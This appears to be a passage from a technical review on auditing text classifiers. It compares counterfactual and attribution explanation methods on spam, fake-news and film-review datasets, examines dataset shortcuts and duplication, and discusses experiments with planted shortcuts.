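SEDC, Growing Net and Growing Language edit words directly, and they found counterfactuals for 90% to 98% of reviews. On spam detection, SEDC flipped the classifier's label for only 42% to 56% of texts, while xSPELLS, which decodes a whole new text from an altered encoding, did so for 91% to 98%. CounterfactualGAN succeeded on half of the reviews but on only 3% to 14% of phone messages.

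On spam, the number of counterfactuals each method finds also depends heavily on the type of classifier. Growing Net found counterfactuals for 84 messages with DistilBERT but only 29 with the random forest, whereas Growing Language found them for 17 with DistilBERT and 61 with the random forest. An auditor who doesn't know which type of classifier the provider uses can't choose between the two methods from these figures.

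Delaunay and colleagues attribute the poor results on spam to special characters and informal language. That could well explain why Growing Net struggles, since a thesaurus has no entry for "ansr", but SEDC only deletes words, so it doesn't need one. Another possible explanation is that many of the 100 messages were harmless. Ramon and colleagues explained only texts that their classifiers had placed in the class of interest, because classifiers often give the other label by default when they find no evidence for that class. If a spam filter works this way, deleting words from a harmless message will rarely turn it into spam. SEDC's flip rate would then depend mostly on how many of the 100 messages the filter had marked as spam.

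This is a guess, since Delaunay and colleagues don't report flip rates separately for the two labels, but the results from Ramon and colleagues are consistent with it. They tested SEDC on 13 datasets, including three text datasets (tweets about airlines, tweets sorted by topic, and newsgroup posts). On those three, SEDC found a counterfactual of at most 30 words for over 99% of the texts they tried to explain. Their classifiers were simpler than DistilBERT, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

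The researchers used a different procedure for Polyjuice, supplying test texts until they had 100 counterfactuals. Its figures are still probably about right, because McAleese and Keane ran it on 1,000 sentences from film reviews with a BERT classifier and got a flip rate of 0.35, close to the 0.29 to 0.33 in the table.

McAleese and Keane compared five methods on those sentences and on 1,000 examples from QNLI, a dataset of question and sentence pairs where the classifier has to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. In the next table, similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, so identical texts score 1. Perplexity measures how badly GPT-2 predicts the text, so lower perplexity should mean more natural language.

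| Method | Flip rate: reviews | Flip rate: questions | Similarity: reviews | Similarity: questions | Perplexity: reviews | Perplexity: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| FIZLE, naive | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |

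CLOSS, which has access to the classifier's internals, did well on both reviews and question pairs. FIZLE, which only prompts a language model, did almost as well on reviews, but its flip rate fell to 0.42 or less on question pairs. McAleese and Keane suggest that on some datasets, reliably identifying which words matter requires access to the classifier's gradients.

FIZLE's results on reviews may therefore not carry over to fake news. McAleese and Keane used GPT-4-Turbo. OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, but a stronger model would still have no access to the classifier.

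### The texts without an explanation

On spam, SEDC had a flip rate of 0.47 with the neural network, so 53 of the 100 decisions have no explanation. The figure is also uncertain because it comes from a sample. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.47 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{100}} = 0.47 \pm 0.098$$

or about 0.37 to 0.57. Growing Net's 0.44 is well inside that range, so the table doesn't establish which of the two works better here. The difference between SEDC and xSPELLS, at 0.98, is far too large to be due to chance.

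For an audit, the 53 missing explanations are a bigger problem than the width of the interval. Suppose the filter marks all 100 messages as spam, 50 because of a single prize word such as "Win" and 50 because they contain many abbreviations, each of which raises the spam score slightly. SEDC can change the label in the first group by deleting one word. In the second group it needs a long combination of deletions, which it often fails to find. Suppose it succeeds on 45 messages in the first group and 2 in the second.

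An auditor who summarises the counterfactuals will report that 45 of 47, or 96%, remove a prize word, but the correct figure for the filter's decisions is 50%. If the auditor had suspected the filter of penalising people who write in abbreviations, this summary would seem to show that it doesn't.

The auditor can avoid the mistake by working out how far the missing cases could change the result. If $m$ of $n$ texts have a counterfactual and $k$ of those fit a pattern, the share of all $n$ texts that fit it lies between

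$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k + (n - m)}{n}$$

With $k = 45$, $m = 47$ and $n = 100$, the share could be anywhere from 45% to 98%. With 98 counterfactuals, 94 of which fit the pattern, the share would be between 94% and 96%. These limits apply only to the 100 sampled messages, so the auditor would need a wider range to cover the filter's other decisions.

The missing cases matter more when a method fails systematically, as Ramon and colleagues found with SHAP-C on a dataset about fraud. With 5,000 random samples, SHAP-C explained 82% of the cases for a linear model and 75% for a nonlinear one. The unexplained cases were those with more than 12 active features, which are the equivalent of words in a text. SHAP had given every feature in these cases a score of zero, so SHAP-C had no ranking to work from, and an auditor would have examined only the smaller cases. Increasing the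 number of samples to 7,000 raised the share explained to as much as 100%.

SEDC failed for a different reason on some of the nonlinear models. Removing any single feature left the score unchanged, so SEDC had to pick one at random and continue from there. After several bad picks, it reached its limit of 50 steps. A longer search might have succeeded, so a result of "no counterfactual found" depends on the search limit as well as the classifier.

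A method can also achieve a perfect flip rate by definition, as Gilo and Markovitch's does by falling back on a training text. If the method returns an unrelated message about dinner for a spam message, the auditor learns very little about the spam message. Audits that use this method should count the substituted texts separately, as missing explanations.

### How much the text changes

Delaunay and colleagues measured minimality in two ways. Levenshtein distance counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. The second measure compares the two texts' encodings from Sentence-BERT, a model designed to represent the meaning of sentences. Growing Net did well on both, and xSPELLS made the largest changes. SEDC's counterfactuals moved further from the original as the classifiers became more complex.

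These results make xSPELLS's success on spam much less useful. Its counterfactual for the message about the Sony DVD player begins "you were your each re not supposed and collect". The filter no longer labels the message as spam, but almost none of the original text is left, so an auditor can't tell which of the original words mattered. SEDC also made a large edit to the same message, blanking out 11 of its 26 words, but it left the other 15 in place.

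The differences in minimality are a little less firm than they look. Delaunay and colleagues tried two ways of preparing texts for the simpler classifiers, plain word counts and tf-idf, which gives more weight to rare words. According to the French version, they chose tf-idf as their reference because more of the differences between methods were statistically significant with it. The effect of this choice is probably small, since they observed only minor variations between the two.

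Average distances can also mislead because methods fail on different texts, and a method that succeeds only on easy texts will seem to make small changes. Ramon and colleagues therefore compared explanation sizes only where every method had succeeded. On the newsgroup posts, the three methods typically needed to remove one or two words, whereas removing words at random took 8 to 11. On the fraud data, however, only small cases remained in the comparison because SHAP-C had failed on the others, and random removal did as well as the three methods.

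Gilo and Markovitch used eight datasets, including spam, but they left spam out of their comparison with other methods because few of the messages were single sentences. On six sets of single sentences, their method changed the equivalent of 9% to 27% of the words, against 56% to 80% for Polyjuice. Their method was also allowed much more computation, with up to 2,000 runs of its language models per text, while Polyjuice wrote ten candidates.

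Gilo and Markovitch's method had mixed results against MiCE, which blanks out parts of a text and has a fine-tuned language model fill them in. Their method did better on short film reviews, changing 21% of the text compared with 26% for MiCE. On business reviews of up to 256 words, it changed 56% and MiCE changed 27%. But its distances were consistently smaller than MiCE's when measured on encodings or sentence structure, so which method does better depends partly on the measure.

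For spam, they report results only for their own method. Its average distance was 26% of the words with a random forest classifier, 29% with logistic regression and 34% with a support vector machine. In an 18-word message, 26% is about five words. The averages include any substituted training texts, so the successful edits may be smaller. When they removed the banks of words typical of each class, the distance with the random forest rose to 36%, so a good supply of replacement words seems to help considerably.

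Comparisons like these show which method makes smaller changes, but they don't show whether an even smaller one exists. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, propose a test that doesn't need a rival method. They feed each counterfactual back into the generator and ask for a counterfactual of that. If a method has edited text A into text B, then A is already a known counterfactual for B. The second edit should therefore be no larger than the first. For a generator $f$ and a distance $d$, they define inconsistency as

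$$\mathrm{inc}(f, x) = \max\left(0,\; d(f(f(x)), f(x)) - d(f(x), x)\right)$$

In their example, MiCE changes "This movie was fantastic!" to "This movie was awful!". When it edits the sentence back to positive, it inserts a stray space, although restoring the original would have been a smaller edit. They ran the test for ten rounds on MiCE, Polyjuice and an attack program called TextFooler, using film reviews and newsgroup posts, and the errors grew as the rounds went on.

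A positive score proves that the method missed a closer counterfactual, but a generator that replaces 15 words on the way out and 15 on the way back scores zero even if fewer replacements would have been enough. The test also assumes that the generator can reverse its edits, so it doesn't work for SEDC, which can't put words back. Auditors who receive explanations from a provider could still use the test by submitting a counterfactual as a new text and asking for an explanation of its label. If the second edit were larger than the first, that would prove the second wasn't minimal.

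### How natural the edited text is

Automatic measures of plausibility give contradictory results. Delaunay and colleagues scored each counterfactual by how well GPT-3 predicted each next word. Polyjuice and SEDC scored worst and CounterfactualGAN best. In McAleese and Keane's comparison of five methods on film reviews, Polyjuice had the lowest perplexity, which should mean its sentences were the most natural.

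Several differences between the studies could explain this. McAleese and Keane scored texts with GPT-2 and took the median, while Delaunay and colleagues used GPT-3 and averages. McAleese and Keane also set Polyjuice to negate the review sentences, while Delaunay and colleagues used all its control codes. It is hard to say which difference matters most.

CounterfactualGAN's high score is a good reason to distrust the measure, because this method turned the Polanski review into nonsense. It also found counterfactuals for very few spam messages and headlines, so its average score on those texts is based on only a handful of examples.

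Polyjuice's low perplexity may also come from straying further from the original texts, since a fluent sentence can have low perplexity even if it is about something else. McAleese and Keane point out that a language model can make a text more predictable by rewriting it more freely, and Polyjuice's sentences were the least similar to the originals.

Gilo and Markovitch also asked people to rate 50 texts from the film-review dataset and 50 counterfactuals from 1 to 5 according to whether each was a movie review. The originals averaged 3.66 and the counterfactuals 3.33. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 50 pairs the study could easily have missed a modest real difference. The question also concerns the topic more than the quality of the writing, since people can still tell when a clumsy sentence is about a film.

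### Run times and training costs

Delaunay and colleagues report average run times per text. These are the ranges across the nine settings:

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| CounterfactualGAN | 1 |
| Growing Net | 1 to 11 |
| SEDC | 12 to 31 |
| Polyjuice | 29 to 82 |
| Growing Language | 34 to 88 |
| xSPELLS | 16 to 219 |

CounterfactualGAN's time of one second per text excludes training, which took 4,300 seconds for the headlines and 6,755 for the phone messages. For 100 messages, training and generation together took about 1 hour and 54 minutes and produced at most 14 counterfactuals. Growing Net found 44 in about 100 seconds with the same neural network. CounterfactualGAN's training time would matter less over a very large number of texts, but an auditor would probably have to retrain it whenever the provider updated the classifier, because it learns to imitate that classifier's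 labels.

Run times also depend heavily on the software, so an auditor shouldn't give much weight to differences of a few seconds. Ramon and colleagues found that SEDC typically took less than 0.2 seconds per text, although many of the newsgroup posts were longer than the texts Delaunay and colleagues used.

If the classifier runs on the provider's servers, the number of queries is likely to matter more. Growing Net's six rounds on the Sony message took 12,000 queries. SEDC could have reached its 11 deletions in about 230 if it never backtracked. If the provider limits queries, Growing Net would be harder to use than SEDC, even though it is faster in the table.

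### Is it worth explaining one black box with another?

Delaunay and colleagues conclude that opaque methods can be overkill for tasks such as sentiment analysis and fake-news detection, because they add complexity without performing significantly better. The researchers also question whether explaining one black box with another adds much transparency.

The flip rates support the practical part of this conclusion. On reviews and headlines, neither xSPELLS nor CounterfactualGAN found clearly more counterfactuals than the methods that edit words. Word editing does not always find more, however, since xSPELLS had a flip rate of 0.91 on reviews with DistilBERT and Growing Net had 0.90. The stronger argument for word editing is that its counterfactuals stay much closer to the original text.

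CLOSS provides some independent support. McAleese and Keane used a simplified version that replaces words without first optimising the numerical encoding, and it still reached flip rates of 0.96 and 0.99. This version needs the classifier's gradients, so the result has little bearing on audits with access only to outputs.

The comparison by Delaunay and colleagues also has limitations. They tested only two fully opaque methods, both with default settings, and one did badly on every task. They designed two of the three transparent methods themselves. They acknowledge that their results may not hold for specialised subjects or other languages, and that plausible edits depend on outside resources, such as language models or a thesaurus, which aren't always available.

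Spam looks like the exception, since xSPELLS found about twice as many counterfactuals there as SEDC did. But xSPELLS replaced nearly the whole message, and Gilo and Markovitch's results suggest that word-by-word editing can work on spam when the search allows insertions and has suitable words to choose from. Their method isn't fully transparent either, because it uses language models to propose and filter edits.

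The objection in principle is only partly right, because the claim about the edit does not depend on whether the new text came from a thesaurus, a neural network or a colleague.

How a generator works matters more when it fails to find a counterfactual. If Growing Net finds nothing in its first round, an auditor can be fairly sure that no single replacement from its thesaurus lists changes the label. If xSPELLS finds nothing, the auditor knows only that some random changes to an encoding didn't produce a text with the other label. An auditor can therefore learn more about the classifier from Growing Net's failures, which is a real advantage when half of the spam messages go unexplained in some settings.

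### What the four measures leave out

None of these comparisons measures faithfulness. Flip rate depends on the labels of the original and edited texts, and minimality depends on the distance between those texts. The plausibility scores come from a separate language model that has no access to the classifier, and run time measures only speed. A method could do well on all four without identifying the words that produced the original label.

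Delaunay and colleagues list four counterfactuals for the headline "Obama To Apply For Political Asylum In Moneygall". SEDC blanked out "Obama To Apply", Growing Net replaced "Apply" with "hold", Growing Language replaced "Political" with "Hilarious", and Polyjuice changed the location to Guantanamo Bay. Even if all four edits are for the same classifier, an auditor still doesn't know whether the label depended on the verb, the adjective, the place or some combination. The headline may also have been so close to the decision boundary that almost any odd replacement would have changed its label.

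High flip rates on reviews may also come largely from the words a generator adds. If replacing almost any adjective with "worst" changes the label, a benchmark counts each replacement as a full success, regardless of what made the original review positive.

Ramon and colleagues' comparison with random removal comes closer to testing the claim about the decision. On the newsgroup posts, removing the words that SEDC chose had far more effect than removing words chosen at random. An auditor can run the same check on a single text by making random edits of the same size. If most of them also change the label, the auditor has no particular reason to treat the words in the counterfactual as the explanation.

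## What classifiers can learn from the three kinds of data

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the classes in its training data, which may not be what the labels are supposed to mean. An auditor should therefore find out where the real and fabricated articles came from before interpreting counterfactuals for a fake-news classifier. The datasets that Delaunay and colleagues used to compare counterfactual generators show why.

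| Dataset | Texts | Neural network | Random forest | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 4,025 | 84% | 84% | 91% |
| Film reviews | 10,660 | 72% | 67% | 82% |
| Phone messages (spam) | 8,559 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each classifier was trained on a random 70% of the texts and tested on the other 30%. Because the split was random, the training and test texts come from the same sources, so we can't tell from a classifier's accuracy whether it has only learned to recognise those sources.

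### Publishers, dates and topics in fake news

Delaunay and colleagues assembled the headline dataset by taking real headlines from one collection on Kaggle, a site where people share datasets, and fabricated ones from another. A classifier can therefore use any difference between the two collections, such as a difference in their usual topics or phrasing, to predict the label.

The random forest can't have reached 84% by checking facts, because its only input is word counts and it has no outside information to check claims against. It must have learned that certain words are more common in one class. Some of those words may be typical of fabricated news in general, and others only of these two collections.

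The widely used "Fake and Real News" corpus has a similar problem. According to *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), its two classes differ systematically in origin and house style as well as in truthfulness. Many applied studies report accuracies above 99% on public fake-news corpora.

*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy et al., 2021) measures how well a classifier can do by recognising the publisher. It uses NELA, a collection of articles taken directly from news sites, and labels each article with its site's reliability rating. These labels are sometimes wrong for individual articles. For example, an ordinary Daily Mail report about a politician suing a comedian is labelled unreliable because the site has a low rating.

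Zhou and colleagues first split the articles into training and test data at random. They then split them by site, so that no site appeared in both sets. In a third experiment, they returned to the random split but shuffled the labels among the sites, so that the labels no longer reflected reliability. RoBERTa is a language model similar to BERT. Guessing would score 50% in all three experiments.

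| Classifier and input | Random split | Unseen sites | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, titles | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

With shuffled labels, RoBERTa could reach 95.0% only by recognising the sites. This shows what RoBERTa can do when it has nothing else to learn, so Zhou and colleagues go a little too far when they infer that the models bypass the real task. The fall from 96.9% to 80.4% on unseen sites is better evidence that RoBERTa also relied on recognising sites when the labels were genuine. But 80.4% is still well above guessing, so it must have learned something that carries over to other sites.

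It is hard to say what that was. The 80.4% is an average over five ways of dividing the sites, and the individual results ranged from below 60% to above 90%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa did better on sites that resembled its training sites, so they gave each test site $s$ a score:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s) = \frac{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the nearest training site with the opposite label}}{\text{distance from } s \text{ to the nearest training site with the same label}}$$

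The ten sites whose articles RoBERTa classified most accurately scored 1.9 to 2.5 times as high as the ten it classified least accurately, depending on the measure of distance. This fits their suspicion, but the evidence is partly circular. They calculated the distances from RoBERTa's encoding of the articles, which also determines the label it chooses. Articles that it classifies correctly will therefore tend to lie near training articles with the same label, regardless of their style.

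Dates can reveal the label too. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) trained random forests on only a text's date, or on the first three digits of a tweet's ID, which show roughly when it was posted. The forests predicted the labels much better than chance in three article collections (ISOT, BanFakeNews and TI-CNN), and the problem was extreme in two tweet collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16. A text classifier that never sees the date can still pick up on names and events that were in the news at the time. Only a small fraction of the datasets in the guide include dates, so it is hard to rule out the same problem in the others.

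Zhou and colleagues also looked for an effect of time by training on articles from 2018 and testing on each month of 2019. They found no clear decline in performance as the gap grew, but they caution that a longer gap or a major event such as COVID-19 might give a different result.

Topic shortcuts can arise from how fact-checkers choose stories. FakeNewsNet takes its articles and labels from fact-checking websites, and most of its unreliable articles have clickbait titles about celebrities. When Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the titles, the words that counted most towards "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer". The logistic regression reached about 78%, and a BERT-based model that also used the article text reached only 81%. Counterfactuals might work well here, since replacing "Brad Pitt" with an unknown name could change the predicted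 label and alert the auditor to the shortcut.

A pattern in one dataset may be missing from another. In one of the 16 datasets in *Truth over Tricks* (2025), 484 of 500 fake items have a subjective style, but in another only 42 of 500 do. If a classifier learned from the first dataset to treat subjective writing as fake, it would miss most of the fake items in the second.

### One headline with two explanations

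Growing Language changed the label of "Obama To Apply For Political Asylum In Moneygall" by replacing "Political" with "Hilarious". Delaunay and colleagues don't give either label, so suppose the classifier labelled the original fabricated and the edited version real.

Someone who thinks the classifier detects falsehood can easily explain this. The claim that a president is applying for political asylum is extraordinary and false. "Hilarious asylum" reads more like a joke about a trip to Ireland, so the edit removes the claim.

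But the result could be explained equally well by the classifier detecting the publisher. If the real headlines include a lot of light entertainment, "hilarious" will be more common in them than in the fabricated headlines, and adding it would make any headline look more like part of the real collection. Both explanations predict the same change of label, so this counterfactual gives an auditor no reason to prefer one.

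The auditor has to vary truth and publisher independently to tell whether a classifier detects falsehood or the publisher. For example, Obama visited Moneygall in 2011, so the auditor could write a true headline about the visit in the style of each collection. A classifier that detects falsehood should label both versions real, whereas one that detects the publisher should label them differently. The auditor could then keep the style the same and make the claim false, which should change the label only if the classifier detects falsehood.

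Rewritten headlines may contain new cues of their own, so it is safer to add existing headlines in four groups. Reliable publishers sometimes print false stories and later retract them, and publishers with a low rating also print accurate ones. Suppose that the classifier labels these shares of each group fabricated:

| Publishers | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the real collection | 10% | 12% |
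| Those in the fabricated collection | 85% | 90% |

Falsehood raises the share by 2 points in the first row and 5 in the second. Changing the publisher raises it by 75 points for true headlines and 78 for false ones. From these invented figures, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the classifier mostly detects publishers. The four groups would need to cover similar topics, because otherwise the difference between publishers might come from a difference in topic, such as politics versus entertainment. The test requires only the classifier's outputs and someone to check the facts.

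Testing on unseen publishers, as Zhou and colleagues did, is easier but wouldn't settle this question. Unreliable publishers may share a sensational style, so a classifier that had learned the style could do well on new publishers without detecting falsehood.

### Perfect accuracy on spam

All three classifiers reached 100% accuracy on the phone messages. The test set had about 2,568 messages, so if Delaunay and colleagues rounded to whole percentages, a classifier could have made up to 12 errors. Even 12 errors would be unusually few for a random forest. *Optimized SMS Spam Detection* reports 98.03% accuracy for simpler methods and 99.6% for a model that includes DistilBERT, both on the standard public collection of text messages.

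The origin of the 8,559 messages is unclear. Delaunay and colleagues downloaded them from Kaggle and cite a 2006 study of text-message filtering, but the standard collection, UFSCar's *SMS Spam Collection*, has only 5,574 messages. The two datasets probably overlap. A sample message at the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the standard collection, offers a "super Sony DVD recorder" and asks for replies to 82277. The message about the Algarve that Delaunay and colleagues print offers a Sony DVD player and has the same reply number.

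Near-copies like these make a randomly split test set too easy. If one message is in the training data and the other in the test data, a classifier can recognise the test message by its reply number without learning much about spam in general.

Exact copies would make it easier still. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a version of the collection with 5,572 messages, of which about 13.4% are spam. That makes roughly 747 spam messages and 4,825 legitimate ones. If someone had balanced the classes by including every spam message five times, the total would be

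$$4{,}825 + 5 \times 747 = 8{,}560$$

which is one more than Delaunay and colleagues report. This may be a coincidence, and they don't mention any copying. But if someone did copy the messages before the random split, the chance that a spam message in the test data had at least one identical copy in the training data would be about

$$1 - 0.3^4 = 0.992$$

The classifiers could then have recognised almost all the spam from memory. *On the Validity of a New SMS Spam Collection* did check the standard collection for duplicates, because the collection extended an earlier database built from roughly the same sources. That check can't rule out copies added later. Counting identical messages in the file that Delaunay and colleagues used would settle the question.

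Even without duplicates, the standard collection may offer classifiers a shortcut. Of its 747 spam messages, 425 come from a British complaints forum, while 3,375 of its 4,827 legitimate messages come from students in Singapore. A classifier could do fairly well by distinguishing British advertising from Singaporean conversation. An auditor could test for this by adding a Singaporean expression such as "lah" to spam messages, or by submitting personal messages from British people.

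### E-mail collections and newer spam

E-mail datasets often combine sources in the same way. In *PhishSigma++* (2026), 11,419 of the 14,571 benign e-mails (78%) come from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and none of the malicious e-mails do. A classifier could therefore identify much of the benign mail from the company's name, its employees' names or a date from that period.

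SpamAssassin was the only source in that dataset to supply both benign and malicious e-mails, and its spam was harder to classify than the phishing e-mails from the other sources. The classifier may have relied partly on recognising sources, which wouldn't help where a source contains both classes. The difference in content between ordinary spam and phishing could also explain the result.

*AURA* (2026) collects some results from studies that tested filters on unfamiliar mail. In the next table, F1 combines the share of malicious mail that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. AUC is the chance that a malicious e-mail gets a higher score than a legitimate one, and MCC is the correlation between predicted and true labels. A perfect filter would score 1 on each measure, but scores on different measures can't be compared.

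| System | Unfamiliar mail | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter | phishing rephrased by a language model | F1 | 0.968 | 0.888 |
| SpamAssassin's filter | phishing rephrased by a language model | F1 | 0.958 | 0.877 |
| A meta-learner, which combines other classifiers | a 2024 collection | AUC | 0.999 | 0.761 |
| BERT | mail from other collections | MCC | 0.94 | 0.72 |

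The two filters in the first rows lost about 8 points when a language model rephrased the phishing mail. Rephrasing should leave the scam intact, so both filters probably depended partly on wording that scammers can easily change. The system that *AURA* introduces dropped less on unfamiliar mail, from 0.986 to about 0.95.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for text messages. A BERT classifier trained on messages from 2012 to 2024 detected phishing messages in Smishtank, a separate collection published in 2024. But all 913 test messages were malicious, so the test couldn't measure false alarms, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The new messages were also very similar in meaning to the training data, so this was a fairly easy test of newer spam.

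Language models can also write the training data. In *A Balanced Dataset for Spam and Smishing Detection using Large Language Models*, Munoz and Islam (2025) published 10,191 legitimate and spam text messages that they created with a language model. If a dataset instead combined machine-written spam with legitimate messages from people, a classifier could learn to detect machine-written text. It might then block legitimate messages from people who use a language model to help with their English. An auditor could check for this by having a language model rephrase legitimate messages and counting how many the classifier then marks as spam.

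### Film reviews

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing a simple classifier with a strong one as a quick check on a dataset. If the simple one does almost as well and relies on odd words, the data probably contain a shortcut. By this check, film reviews look the least suspicious of the three datasets that Delaunay and colleagues compared. DistilBERT beat the simpler classifiers by 10 and 15 points on reviews and by 7 on headlines, but only matched them on phone messages. The check is only a rough guide, since spam may simply be easy to recognise from words like "prize".

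The random forest is less accurate on reviews and misclassifies about a third of them, so it probably mislabelled about 33 of the 100 reviews whose classifications Delaunay and colleagues tried to explain. A counterfactual for one of these shows how changing the text would produce the correct label, and an auditor should analyse it separately from counterfactuals for correctly labelled reviews.

Reviews can also contain shortcuts. A longer review may end with a score such as "8/10", and a classifier could rely on the score instead of the argument. If most training reviews of Polanski's films were positive, the word "Polanski's" could also raise the chance of a positive label. An auditor could test this by putting other directors' names into the same reviews and recording how the probabilities change.

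A random split can hide this kind of shortcut if reviews of the same film end up in both the training and test data. A provider could check by holding out all reviews of some films from training and comparing accuracy on those films with accuracy on a random split. An auditor who sees only the classifier's outputs could get similar evidence from reviews of films released after it was trained.

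## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know what the classifier used, and they can't read that from the weights of a network like BERT. They can instead plant a shortcut in the training data. Once they confirm that the trained classifier relies on it, they know the right explanation and can check whether a method finds it.

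### Planting a shortcut in reviews and comments

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used this design to compare feature attribution methods. They worked with short film reviews of about 20 words, film reviews roughly ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. They copied random texts from each dataset, inserted made-up words that appeared nowhere else, and relabelled the copies according to a rule. Adding the copies made each dataset 20% larger.

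Under the simplest rule, a text containing one of the made-up words, *A*, gets one label, and a text containing another, *B*, gets the other label. Under the "word in context" rule, *A* and *B* determine the label only if a third made-up word is also present. Under the "ordered pair" rule, *A* and *B* are both present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The harder rules resemble real shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT classifiers trained on long film reviews largely ignored the rest of the text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The word "3" alone does not have this effect, because the shortcut depends on the other words being present and in the right order.

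They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word, and tested them on new texts that all contained planted words. Classifiers trained with the planted words were right at least 99.7% of the time. Those trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in these texts predicted the label. The rule also didn't depend on what a review said, so the classifiers trained with the planted words must have relied on them even in reviews that expressed the opposite opinion. On ordinary texts, planting the shortcut reduced average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would hardly notice it.

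### How often attribution methods find the planted words

Bastings and colleagues scored each method by its precision over a set of test texts $D$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of planted words, and $\mathrm{top}_k(x)$ is the set of $k$ words that the method ranks highest in text $x$. For one planted word in a 20-word review, a random ranking would score about 0.05.

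The experiments covered LIME and three methods that need the classifier's gradients. The first scores a word by the length of its gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers representing the word. The second multiplies the gradient by those numbers. The third, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over many steps between a blank baseline text and the real one. Each cell below gives the precision for one word, word in context and ordered pair, in that order.

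| Method | Classifier | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
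| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | BERT | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | LSTM | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |

Gradient length is almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically finds only one word of a pair. Gradient times input works much better for the LSTM than for BERT. A test with a single planted word isn't enough, because gradient times input falls from 1.00 to 0.35 for the LSTM on long reviews when the rule involves context.

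Small technical choices can matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision on short reviews from about 0.99 to just over 0.4. Changing the baseline text for integrated gradients reduced its precision on ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14.

Unsurprisingly, then, the methods disagree on ordinary texts. In one review, gradient length gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of all, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. An auditor checking whether the classifier responded to actors' names could have found support for either answer.

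An auditor who sees only labels and probabilities can use LIME but not the gradient methods. LIME nearly always found a single planted word when it had enough altered copies of each text. On toxic comments with BERT, its precision was 0.67 with 100 copies per text and 0.98 with 1,000. For a word in context, its precision on those comments was only 0.59, even with 3,000 copies.

These results probably overstate how well the explanations would work in a real audit, because the planted words predict the label perfectly and ordinary text never uses them in the same role. A cue such as a publisher's house style is spread over many words and predicts the label only some of the time. The scores also come from a single training run per classifier.

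### When nobody knows what to look for

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't know what shortcut a classifier might have learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation with images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class.

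To confirm that a classifier used the tag, they added it to images that the classifier had assigned to another class and counted how often the prediction changed to the tagged class. They treated a classifier as relying on the shortcut if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every planted signal. This check is itself a counterfactual edit repeated over many inputs, so someone who already suspects a particular shortcut can test for it directly. Explanations would be most valuable for suggesting shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

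The ideal heatmap for a classifier that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. The next table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged images resembled this ideal. Identical images score 1 and unrelated images score near 0. The first number in each cell is for a classifier that used the tag, and the second is for one that didn't.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
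| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

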